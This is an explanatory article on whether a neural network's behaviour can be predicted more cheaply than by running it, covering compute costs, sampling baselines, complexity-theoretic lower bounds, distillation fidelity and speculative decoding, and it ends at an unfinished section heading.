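# Can a neural network's behaviour be predicted without running it?

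## What does it mean to predict a network without running it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, its input, into another, its output. It consists of layers of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes part of the next layer's input. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron receives all the activations from the previous layer. An MLP with two hidden layers computes W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)) from an input x, where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the tables of weights.

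A training procedure sets these weights by starting from random numbers and adjusting them gradually until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. This specifies every step of the network's arithmetic but doesn't produce an explanation of what the steps accomplish together. To find the network's output for a given input, one normally carries out the arithmetic from the first layer to the last, which is called a forward pass.

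Sometimes there is a quicker way. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

For the input (3, 1), the neuron h₁ receives 3 − 1 = 2 and outputs 2, while h₂ receives 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs 0. The network adds these to give 2. For any pair of inputs, the network replaces the negative difference with zero and outputs the positive one, which is the distance between the inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. Anyone who knows this can skip both layers, subtract one input from the other and drop the sign. The formula also makes it easy to bound the output over a region of inputs, or to work out its mean and variance over random ones. It is much harder to tell whether a network with billions of weights has any comparable summary.

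### The cost of a forward pass

Nearly all the work in a pass is multiplying activations by weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a layer with N × P weights takes 2NP floating-point operations (FLOPs), according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. An MLP thus needs about two FLOPs per weight. The example network has six weights and needs about twelve FLOPs. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes larger networks, used in a contest opened in 2026 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They have eight layers of 256 neurons, which gives 8 × 256² = 524,288 weights, so one pass takes about a million FLOPs. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the same rule of thumb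 for many other kinds of layer, provided that the network does not reuse its weights. A network that applies the same weights at many positions in an image needs about two FLOPs per weight at each position.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One pass yields a probability for each token that might come next. The software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so every token of an answer usually needs a separate pass, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* describes. The rule of two FLOPs per weight applies to each token. The rule leaves out attention, the step that compares a token with the ones before it, but attention takes more computation than the rest of the model only in very long texts, beyond about 64,000 tokens for a model whose layers are 8,000 numbers wide.

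Many recent models also leave most of their weights unused at each step. According to the model card *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's open-weight language model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them to process each token. It sends each token through only 16 of its 896 parallel blocks, called experts. Processing a token therefore takes roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, and a thousand-token answer takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁴.

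### Three prediction problems

Predicting a network can mean working out its output for one input, proving something about a whole set of inputs, or estimating its average behaviour. A method that is good at one of these tasks may be useless for the others.

For a single input, a shortcut is hard to find because it has to improve on one forward pass, which is exact and, for a small network, takes very little computation. The main reason to look for one is to save computation, which matters more as models get larger. A language model produces an answer through a series of passes, so the shortcut has to improve on the whole series. The same prompt can also produce different answers, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with the probability that a given prompt elicits a given behaviour, such as usable instructions for making chlorine gas.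 Measuring that probability directly means generating many complete answers to the same prompt. But if the behaviour is one exact string of words, a single pass over the prompt and the string is enough, because the string's probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

A guarantee covers every input in some set, so the task is to prove that a property holds for all of them or find a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the most widely studied case, local robustness, which requires an image classifier to give the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. They consider ordinary testing insufficient for avionics or medical diagnosis, where errors are intolerable, because each test checks only one input. A single failing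 run disproves the property, but successful runs prove it only if they cover the entire set.

Running the network on every input in the set is rarely possible. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 grey image can stay as it is or move one shade up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴. If the pixels can take any real value, the set is infinite. Brute force is therefore impractical, and the difficulty is finding a shortcut that finishes at all. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every case.

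Finally, an average summarises the outputs over a distribution of inputs, which is a rule for how likely each input is. The probability of an event is also an average, of a quantity that is 1 for inputs on which the event happens and 0 for the others. The weights stay fixed and only the input varies. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, because much of the theory of deep learning instead holds the input fixed and averages over random weights, and so describes a typical network rather than a particular one.

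A shortcut here must beat sampling (the Monte Carlo method), which draws N inputs at random, runs the network on each and averages the outputs. If a single output has variance σ² around the true mean, the sum of N outputs has variance Nσ², because the variances of independent draws add up. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the average has a mean squared error of σ²/N and a typical error of σ/√N. Four times as many runs therefore halve the typical error, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. For the contest network above, a typical error of one per cent of σ takes 10,000 passes, or about 10¹⁰ FLOPs.

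σ is the only property of the network that appears in the formula. Sampling works equally well on a network that nobody understands, which makes it a strong baseline. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses it as the standard for a calculation from the weights, which should achieve a squared error of at most ε²σ² in the time of 1/ε² passes. Researchers also use sampling to check the results of alternative methods. The average output of the contest networks has no closed form, as the host platform AIcrowd explains, so the organisers obtain the reference values from a large pool of random runs. Wu and colleagues used 2³⁴ runs, about 17 billion, for the same purpose. They compare the alternative they hope for to calculating the area under a curve with a formula for the integral instead of estimating it from the curve's values at random points.

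Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare events. If an event has probability p, the mean squared error after N runs is p(1 − p)/N, which is nearly p/N when p is small. Guessing zero without running the network gives a squared error of p², so the guess is the better estimate once p is below about 1/N. Measuring a probability of one in a million to within ten per cent takes around 100 million runs.

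Tests of language models are much smaller than that. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. Hilton (2025) warns in *Low probability estimation* that a failure no test finds may still occur in use, and may become much more common when the inputs change.

Solving one of these problems does not necessarily solve the others. If a network fails on one input in a billion, the forecast "no failure" is correct for almost any input. Testing the network on a thousand random inputs will almost certainly give an estimated failure rate of zero, which is off by only one in a billion. But a guarantee that the network never fails would be false, and neither the forecasts nor the estimate indicates which input causes a failure.

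### Judging a shortcut

Methods for predicting a network can be judged by their error and by the compute they use, but neither measure means much alone. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes one that has to find the second-largest of ten numbers. Estimating its accuracy at 10 per cent, the rate of blind guessing, takes no compute, but the true figure is 95.3 per cent. A more useful test compares the errors of two methods that use the same number of FLOPs. For guarantees, error has to be measured differently, because a sound verifier never confirms a false property but may often return "unknown" if it uses little compute.

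When counting the computation a prediction takes, it is easy to overlook the preparation. A table of all the answers makes prediction trivial, but someone had to run the network to fill it in. The Alignment Research Center faced a similar problem when it proposed giving its estimator a description of the network's structure as advice, because the advice could contain the answer. It therefore required good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for the advice to contain all the answers. It would accept preparation that took as much computation as training the network.

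How much preparation is worthwhile depends on how often the result will be used. Suppose a surrogate, a model that imitates the original using less compute, has a tenth of the original's weights and learns from T tokens of its output. Training takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, while a forward pass takes two. Generating the examples takes T passes of the original, and training on them takes as much compute as another 0.3T passes. Each token the surrogate then handles saves nine-tenths of a pass, so it must handle about 1.4T tokens to make up for the compute spent creating it. That is a small number for a model that serves the public, but it may be far more than a single safety test needs.

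The last criterion is whether the prediction holds on unfamiliar inputs. An observer who has seen the example network run only on pairs in which x₁ is the larger number could conclude that "output = x₁ − x₂", since this rule fits every one of those runs. But on (1, 3) the rule gives −2, while the network gives 2. More runs of the same kind would never expose the mistake, but inspecting the weights of h₂ would. This is one reason to prefer predictions that follow from a network's structure, when they are available, to predictions that extrapolate from its past runs.

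Some ways of saving computation hardly count as prediction. For example, language-model software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so the model does not have to process the whole text again for each new token. This saves a lot of computation, but the answer still comes from the network's own arithmetic.

A partial run is a more doubtful case. One can compute the first few layers and guess the output from their activations, which is partly running the network and partly predicting it. In the example network, computing h₁ alone uses two of the six weights, so it takes about a third as much computation as a full pass. h₁ equals the correct output whenever x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and is zero for every other input. Running a smaller model in place of the original is also doubtful, because although the original never runs, the smaller model still needs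 a forward pass of its own, and its answers may be just as hard to explain. It can be a good shortcut if it is accurate enough and takes little enough computation, but its agreement with the original on familiar inputs is only a record of past cases, like the observer's rule for pairs in which x₁ was the larger.

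## Could one method predict any network's answer faster than running it?

A general shortcut would be a single procedure that takes any network's weights and an input, and returns the output with much less computation than a forward pass. If the network has only one input to handle, such a procedure can save very little computation. For example, the network might be a single neuron that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If none of the input numbers is zero, changing any one weight changes the output, so a procedure that skips a weight will sometimes be wrong. The procedure must therefore read every weight, which takes one step per weight, while the forward pass takes only two FLOPs per weight.

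A prediction method has more room to save work if the same network will handle many inputs, because the method can analyze the weights once and reuse the results. It also has more room with a language model, which uses its weights again for every token. Reading all of Kimi K3's weights once takes about one-seventieth as many steps as generating a thousand-token answer. Theorists have found limits that apply in these cases too, but some restrict storage or parallel time instead of total work, and several rest on unproved assumptions.

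### How much a summary must contain

Suppose a procedure analyses a network once, produces a summary of s bits, and then answers every question from the summary alone. There are only 2ˢ possible summaries, and networks that compute different functions need different summaries. The summary must therefore have at least log₂ F bits, where F is the number of different functions that networks of the same size can compute.

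F can be very large. For example, a network could take a string of ten bits as input and have one hidden neuron for each of the 1,024 possible strings. The neuron for a string a computes ReLU(m − 9), where m is the number of positions at which the input agrees with a, so it outputs 1 if the input is a and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has an output weight of 0 or 1. Every choice of these weights gives a different function, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions and the summary needs 1,024 bits, as many as it takes to store the output weights. A summary that may give the wrong answer on a tenth of the inputs still needs about 544 bits.

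Ordinary networks contain some duplication, since swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. Exploiting this duplication saves little, because in a layer of 256 neurons the possible orderings account for only about 1,700 of the roughly two million bits that the layer's weights take up.

The counting argument needs no unproved assumption, but it sets a minimum only on a predictor's storage, not on its running time. The example network has 11,264 weights, so running it once takes about 22,500 FLOPs, but a program that keeps the 1,024 output weights in a table can answer by looking up one entry. The argument also covers every possible setting of the weights, while training may mostly produce functions from a much smaller set that have short summaries.

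### Networks that copy circuits

Networks can imitate digital logic, which limits how quickly any one method could predict them all. If x and y are bits, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, which makes it an AND gate, and 1 − x is a NOT gate. These gates are enough to build any Boolean circuit, so a network with roughly one neuron per gate and one layer per level can copy the circuit. Predicting every network is therefore at least as hard as the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit on a given input.

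Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete. P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no larger than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be converted into a case of it with little computation.

This matters for parallel computing. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions on one processor, but only about log₂ n rounds if many processors add them in pairs. NC is the class of problems that a reasonable number of processors can solve in at most a fixed power of log n rounds. If circuit value belonged to NC, so would everything in P. Most theorists doubt that, but they have no proof, and Chukhin (2026) describes unconditional lower bounds for general computation as far beyond current techniques in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*.

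A forward pass already computes all the neurons in a layer in parallel, so its parallel time depends mainly on the number of layers. If P and NC differ, no method can reduce that time for every network to a fixed power of the logarithm of the network's size, which for a million layers might mean a few hundred parallel steps. A method could still halve the number of steps or cut the arithmetic by nine-tenths. The argument also doesn't rule out faster methods for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, which already run quickly in parallel.

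### Computational irreducibility

Since the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued more broadly that many simple systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds their state after n steps with much less work than carrying out the steps. His fullest account is *A New Kind of Science* (2002). His best-known example is rule 30, which acts on a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 and the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, or if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1.

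Rule 90 looks just as simple. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. But rule 90 has a shortcut. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away from it started as 1, so one operation per cell replaces 1,024 steps. The same shortcut works for every power of two. Wolfram conjectured that rule 30, his favourite example, has no comparable formula. He still had no proof in 2019, when he offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth value in its middle column takes at least about n operations.

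He applied the idea to neural networks in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He trained very simple systems, including grids in which each cell follows one of two cellular-automaton rules, by making random changes and keeping those that did not make the results worse. The systems learned their tasks, but he could rarely explain how the solutions worked. He concluded that machine learning assembles useful pieces of irreducible computation, and that a trained network need not have a short explanation.

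Wolfram's experiments are evidence that training can succeed without producing a mechanism that people recognise. They don't prove that no shortcut exists, since someone who watched rule 90 run without knowing the formula might also judge it irreducible. He expects irreducible systems to contain pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts work. His principle is therefore a conjecture about particular systems, not a theorem about trained networks.

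In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a related result, the time hierarchy theorem. It establishes that some problems a program can solve in T steps have no substantially faster solution. To see why, suppose a fast predictor could forecast the answer of every program that runs for T steps. One could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and returns the opposite answer. The forecast would be wrong, so a predictor that is right about every such program must take nearly as long as the program itself.

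### What chain of thought adds

That proof needs a program that can run for at least as long as the predictor. A single forward pass can't do this because it stops after a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that anything a transformer, the design behind most language models, computes in one pass with limited numerical precision can also be computed by a circuit with gates that count their inputs. The circuit's depth stays constant however long the prompt is. Such circuits probably cannot solve P-complete problems.

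A language model can get past this limit by writing intermediate text, known as chain of thought. Each token feeds into the next pass, so writing a thousand tokens runs a thousand passes in sequence. To evaluate a deep circuit, for instance, the model can write down the gates' values one at a time, using the earlier values to work out the later ones. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out T steps of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing T tokens.

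Combined with the hierarchy theorem, this shows, without any unproved assumption, that for some transformers no program, even one written for that specific transformer, can predict the answer after T tokens in many fewer than T steps. But this limit is far below the computation needed to run the model. Kimi K3 takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, so a predictor could skip nearly all of that arithmetic and still take one step per token.

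The proof also uses weights designed to imitate a Turing machine. A trained model may write a long chain of thought when its answer depends on only a small part of it. Measuring how much serial work a task needs is difficult even for arithmetic. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) derives bounds on the number of intermediate tokens needed for multiplication, but these bounds apply to specified mathematical models and do not measure how much reasoning deployed systems need.

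### Orthogonal vectors and the cost of attention

The most relevant evidence about total work comes from a search problem called orthogonal vectors. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about n² comparisons. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no algorithm can solve this problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0, even if the vectors have only c log n positions for a large enough constant c.

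A small network can do much of this search. It has one hidden neuron for each b in the second list, which computes ReLU(1 − a·b), where a is the input and a·b counts the positions at which both vectors have a 1. Each neuron outputs 1 if its two vectors are orthogonal and 0 otherwise, and the network adds up these outputs. Running the network on every a in the first list is the exhaustive search. A general method that prepared this network in n^1.9 steps and then predicted each output in n^0.9 steps would refute the conjecture. Its predictions would only need to be accurate enough to distinguish 0 from 1 or more.

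The obstacle remains even with more preparation. *SETH-based Lower Bound for Dynamic Degeneracy* (2026) considers methods that can spend any fixed power of a circuit's size m on preparation, then must report the output after each change to the input. If the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, no such method can handle a change in m^(1−ε) steps on average. This would also rule out a predictor that answered every new input that quickly after such preparation.

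The orthogonal vectors problem also limits shortcuts inside a transformer. In attention, each of n tokens has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value v. The output for token i is an average of all the values, with token j's value weighted in proportion to e^(qᵢ·kⱼ). The direct calculation uses all n² pairs of tokens. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde showed that a much faster method would also give a much faster way to solve orthogonal vectors (*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, 2022).

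The proof first converts the problem into a search for a pair of vectors with a·b ≥ t. It then sets the queries and keys so that, before normalisation, token i receives the sum of e^(C aᵢ·bⱼ) over all j, with C = 2 log n. If no pair reaches the threshold t, every sum is at most n e^(C(t−1)). If a pair does, some sum is at least e^(Ct), which is n times larger, so a rough approximation of the sums is enough to determine whether such a pair exists. The bound extends to normalised attention if the permitted error is a fixed percentage of each output.

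Such constructions need large numbers in the queries and keys. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) describes a threshold that Josh Alman and Zhao Song found in 2023 for vectors with about log n coordinates. If the size of the coordinates grows more slowly than √log n, a method can approximate attention accurately in little more than n steps. If it grows at least that fast, the same accuracy takes about n² steps, assuming that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard.

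Attention can be computed in fewer than about n² steps for n tokens when its vectors have few coordinates, however large those coordinates are. Gupta and colleagues' *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) gave an algorithm that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps for any fixed number of coordinates d. Huang and Chen reduced the exponent to 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1), which makes the time nearly proportional to n for two or three coordinates. With 128 coordinates, a common size in language models, the exponent is about 1.97. For a million tokens, that reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 1.5, before counting the algorithm's overheads. Even a perfect shortcut for attention would not speed up the rest of the pass, which is most of the computation except in very long texts.

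### The refuted hypotheses

Until October 2026, the main reason to believe the orthogonal vectors conjecture was a stronger assumption about logic, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It builds on a hypothesis about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that there is a constant c > 0 for which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. SETH is about k-SAT, the same problem with k alternatives per clause. It holds that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

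AI systems refuted both hypotheses. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2 to the power n log log n/√log n, for every fixed k. This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH and therefore SETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a separate algorithm. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm without human input, in 14 million tokens of output.

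The reduction from SAT to orthogonal vectors splits the n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) settings. For every setting of a half, it creates a vector with one position per clause, with 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. A vector from one half is orthogonal to a vector from the other exactly when the combined setting satisfies every clause. With N = 2^(n/2) vectors in each list, an orthogonal-vectors algorithm taking N^1.9 steps would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps. Under SETH that was impossible for large k, but an even faster algorithm now exists.

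The attention bounds that Duman Keles and colleagues and Alman and Song stated under SETH have therefore lost that support, as has the bound on circuits with changing inputs. But all of these proofs use the orthogonal vectors problem as an intermediate step, and Huang and Chen point out that the attention bounds still follow if one assumes the orthogonal vectors conjecture directly. A fast SAT algorithm does not provide a fast search for orthogonal vectors, because the proofs convert SAT into orthogonal vectors and the conversion doesn't work in reverse. Chukhin reports that the conjecture remains open. The refutations don't affect the counting argument, the hierarchy theorem or Ladner's theorem, none of which needs an unproved assumption. The limit on parallel time that follows from Ladner's theorem does assume that P and NC differ, but the refutations don't contradict that assumption.

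It is less clear how much confidence the conjecture deserves. Its remaining support is largely that nobody has found a sufficiently fast algorithm, and three other standard assumptions with that kind of support were refuted in autumn 2026. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, refuted two of them, which concerned how fast an algorithm can find three numbers that sum to zero and how fast it can find shortest paths in networks of roads or links. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, then refuted the third, largely with AI, and notes that all three refutations used algebraic algorithms.

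Chukhin proves a version of the conjecture for circuits with a fixed number of levels of AND and OR gates, when the vectors' length is a suitable power of log n. Such a circuit can carry out the exhaustive search with three levels. But these circuits cannot efficiently determine even whether a string contains an odd number of ones, so the theorem does little to rule out faster algebraic methods.

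Losing a lower bound also doesn't necessarily provide a useful algorithm. Fortnow stresses that the results once derived from ETH and SETH may still be true. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods practical SAT solvers use. For finding three numbers that sum to zero, the improvement from n² to n^1.9992 steps reduces the number of steps by about one per cent for a million numbers, even ignoring overheads.

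Theorists are already looking for weaker assumptions to replace the old ones. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(nᶜ) steps. This assumption would not restore the old support for the orthogonal vectors conjecture, since an algorithm taking 2^(0.95n) steps is much too slow to contradict it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) finds that a hypothesis Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 is still plausible.

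### Worst cases and regular structure

All these limits concern the worst case. They show, or make it plausible, that any fast method fails on some network or input, often one that a theorist built to encode a hard problem. Training doesn't set weights for that purpose, and a fast method that works only on trained networks would not contradict any of the theorems.

Regular structure can greatly reduce the number of operations a calculation needs, even when the calculation looks irreducible. Running N inputs through a layer of N neurons with N incoming weights each means multiplying two N × N tables of numbers, which takes about 2N³ FLOPs if the inputs are processed separately. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to blocks of a larger table reduces the number of operations to about N^2.81. According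 to Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's models have reduced the exponent to just over 2.25. The number of operations per input then grows roughly as N^1.25 instead of N², whatever the weights are, though the exponent leaves out constant factors that may be very large. The method saves operations by processing many inputs together, so it doesn't help with a single input.

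Hashlife, which Bill Gosper published in 1984, speeds up simulation of the Game of Life by exploiting regularity in particular patterns. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Hashlife divides the grid into square blocks, works out how the centre of each block develops and stores the result. When the same block appears elsewhere or later, the program looks up the answer. It also combines small blocks into larger ones that cover twice as many steps, so on repetitive patterns it can jump ahead by billions of steps. The worst-case arguments still apply, because the Game of Life can imitate any circuit, and on patterns with little repetition Hashlife can be slower than ordinary simulation. Whether trained networks contain anything as easy to exploit as a repeated block is an empirical question, and a designer could obfuscate a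 network so that nobody would find any such structure.

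## How well can a cheaper model stand in for the original?

A model that takes less compute to run may give the same answer as the original on nearly all the inputs people use, even if no method predicts every network exactly. This surrogate can be a smaller network trained to imitate the original, a run of the original that skips part of the arithmetic, or a simpler formula. It is meant to reproduce the whole output, whereas some predictors forecast only whether a model will succeed at a task or refuse it.

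Developers usually judge a surrogate by its accuracy on some task, but accuracy doesn't measure fidelity, which is how often the surrogate agrees with the original. Suppose both models answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. They always agree if they give the same wrong answers, but disagree on 20 per cent of questions if their mistakes never coincide. A surrogate that corrects some of the original's mistakes is more accurate on those questions but fails to predict what the original would answer.

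### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For a photograph of a cat, the teacher might give a probability of 0.70 to "cat", 0.25 to "lynx" and 0.05 to "dog". These numbers tell the student more than the correct label does, because they show which wrong answers are nearly right. The usual training objective, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, combines the two kinds of information:

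loss = (1 − w) × (error on the correct label) + w × Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for an answer, q is the student's, and w sets how much the teacher counts. The sum over all possible answers is the KL divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss over many examples. Researchers have also trained a student on averages calculated from the teacher's weights.

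A student model's training target affects whether its probabilities are accurate for real data or for the teacher's answers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares students trained on the teacher's full probabilities with students trained only on its top answer. Students trained on full probabilities were well calibrated on real data, meaning that answers they rated at 70 per cent were correct about 70 per cent of the time. But their probabilities were too low as predictions of the teacher's top answer. Training on the top answer alone corrected this but made the students poorly calibrated on real data.

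Stanton and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that a student often fails to match its teacher exactly, even with enough capacity and training. Some of their students had the same architecture as the teacher, so copying its weights would have reproduced it perfectly, yet they still disagreed with it on many test inputs. The main reason was that training failed to find weights that matched the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports the same shortfall in students that share the teacher's architecture.

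*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) gives figures for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with the image classifier ResNet50 as the teacher and the smaller ResNet18 as the student. Without distillation, the student's top label differed from the teacher's on 26.4 per cent of images. Distillation reduced this only to 23.5 per cent, although it raised the student's accuracy from 68.0 to 70.3 per cent. A measure of the distance between the two models' probabilities fell by more than half, from 0.260 to 0.106. Distillation can thus bring the student's probabilities much closer to the teacher's without making their top labels agree much more often. When the teacher gives two labels nearly equal probability, a small error in the student's probabilities is enough to reverse their order.

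Distillation can also transfer the teacher's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies networks that classify sprays of particles from a collider. Distillation more than halved the average divergence from the teacher across 30 teacher–student pairs. On one group of sprays, a student trained without distillation did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled it towards the teacher's errors. A physicist would count that as a defect, but a surrogate is supposed to reproduce the original's errors.

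Researchers disagree about how closely fidelity and accuracy are related. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, students that agreed more with the teacher also gained more accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship in language models, and on two sets of arithmetic problems the students that agreed more tended to do worse. A student's test score is therefore poor evidence of how well it predicts its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report what the student has lost as well as its score.

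### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes a large language model generate text faster, but it also measures how predictable the model is from one token to the next. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small draft model writes the next g tokens. The large model then processes all of them in one pass, which gives its probabilities at every position. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first rejection and replaces the rejected one with a token chosen by the large model. If it accepts the whole draft, the same pass supplies one extra token.

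The rule for accepting tokens ensures that each token appears with the same probability as it would if the large model were running alone. If the draft model gives a proposed token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software accepts it with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. If the software rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, in proportion to p − q. Suppose the large model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, while the draft model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The draft model proposes A 80 per cent of the time, and the software accepts three-quarters of those proposals, so A appears 60 per cent of the time. B appears the other 40 per cent of the time, half as accepted drafts and half as replacements. The acceptance rate is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities.

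Let a be the acceptance rate, and assume that it is the same for every token and that acceptances are independent. Each pass yields one token from the large model. It also yields the first drafted token with probability a, the second with probability a², since the first must survive too, and so on:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1))/(1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and g = 4, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4. Longer drafts cannot raise it above 1/(1 − a), which is 5 for this value of a.

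The large model still processes every token in the answer, as well as the drafted tokens that are rejected. In this example it processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, about 1.5 times the arithmetic of ordinary generation. The method still saves time because a chip serving few users spends longer fetching weights from memory than multiplying by them. One pass fetches the weights once for all five positions. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) gives the theoretical speed-up as the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + gc, where g is the number of drafted tokens and c is the time of a draft-model pass relative to a large-model pass. If c is 0.05, the speed-up in this example is 2.8 times.

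Speculative decoding therefore doesn't save FLOPs, but its acceptance rates are direct evidence of how often a small model can predict a larger one's output. Leviathan and colleagues measured a rate of about 0.2 even when the draft for a translation model with 11 billion weights came from a table that predicts each token from only the previous one. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Meta's Llama models. The rate can be lower when the two models come from different developers. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) measured 0.54 for an older pair, TinyLlama and Llama 2.

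*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) measured an acceptance rate of about 0.92 on competition mathematics when a model with 1.5 billion weights drafted for a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from the same family. For five drafted tokens, the formula, which assumes that acceptances are independent, predicts 4.94 tokens per pass. The measured figure was 4.97, so the assumption causes little error here.

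Predictability depends heavily on the text. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which has a built-in component for drafting. With three drafted tokens, each pass could yield at most four tokens, and the model averaged 3.34 on coding and 2.09 on role-play. If the acceptance rate is constant within each task, these averages correspond to rates of about 0.88 and 0.57. Simple copying can work even better when the output repeats the input. In *Speculative Decoding* (2026), a method that drafts by matching earlier phrases yielded 7.3 tokens per step on requests to edit code, but 1.4 on school mathematics problems.

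Meng also found that acceptance didn't fall as the reasoning grew longer, at least over the first 8,000 to 12,000 tokens. The draft model failed mostly on words such as "wait", "however" and "check", where the reasoning may change direction. Acceptance on these words was 0.79, or 0.44 with a draft model from another family, while on numbers and operators it stayed at 0.93 or above. Acceptance was highest, near 0.99, when the large model got stuck re-checking its work until it ran out of tokens, and all of its answers in that state were wrong.

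A draft model with a high acceptance rate may still be unable to predict the answer alone, because each draft starts from text that the large model has already corrected. At an acceptance rate of 0.92 per token, the chance that 100 tokens in a row are accepted is about 0.02 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how often the final answers would differ, since two different texts can reach the same conclusion. But the rejected tokens are often ones that can change the course of the solution.

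### Skipping part of the computation
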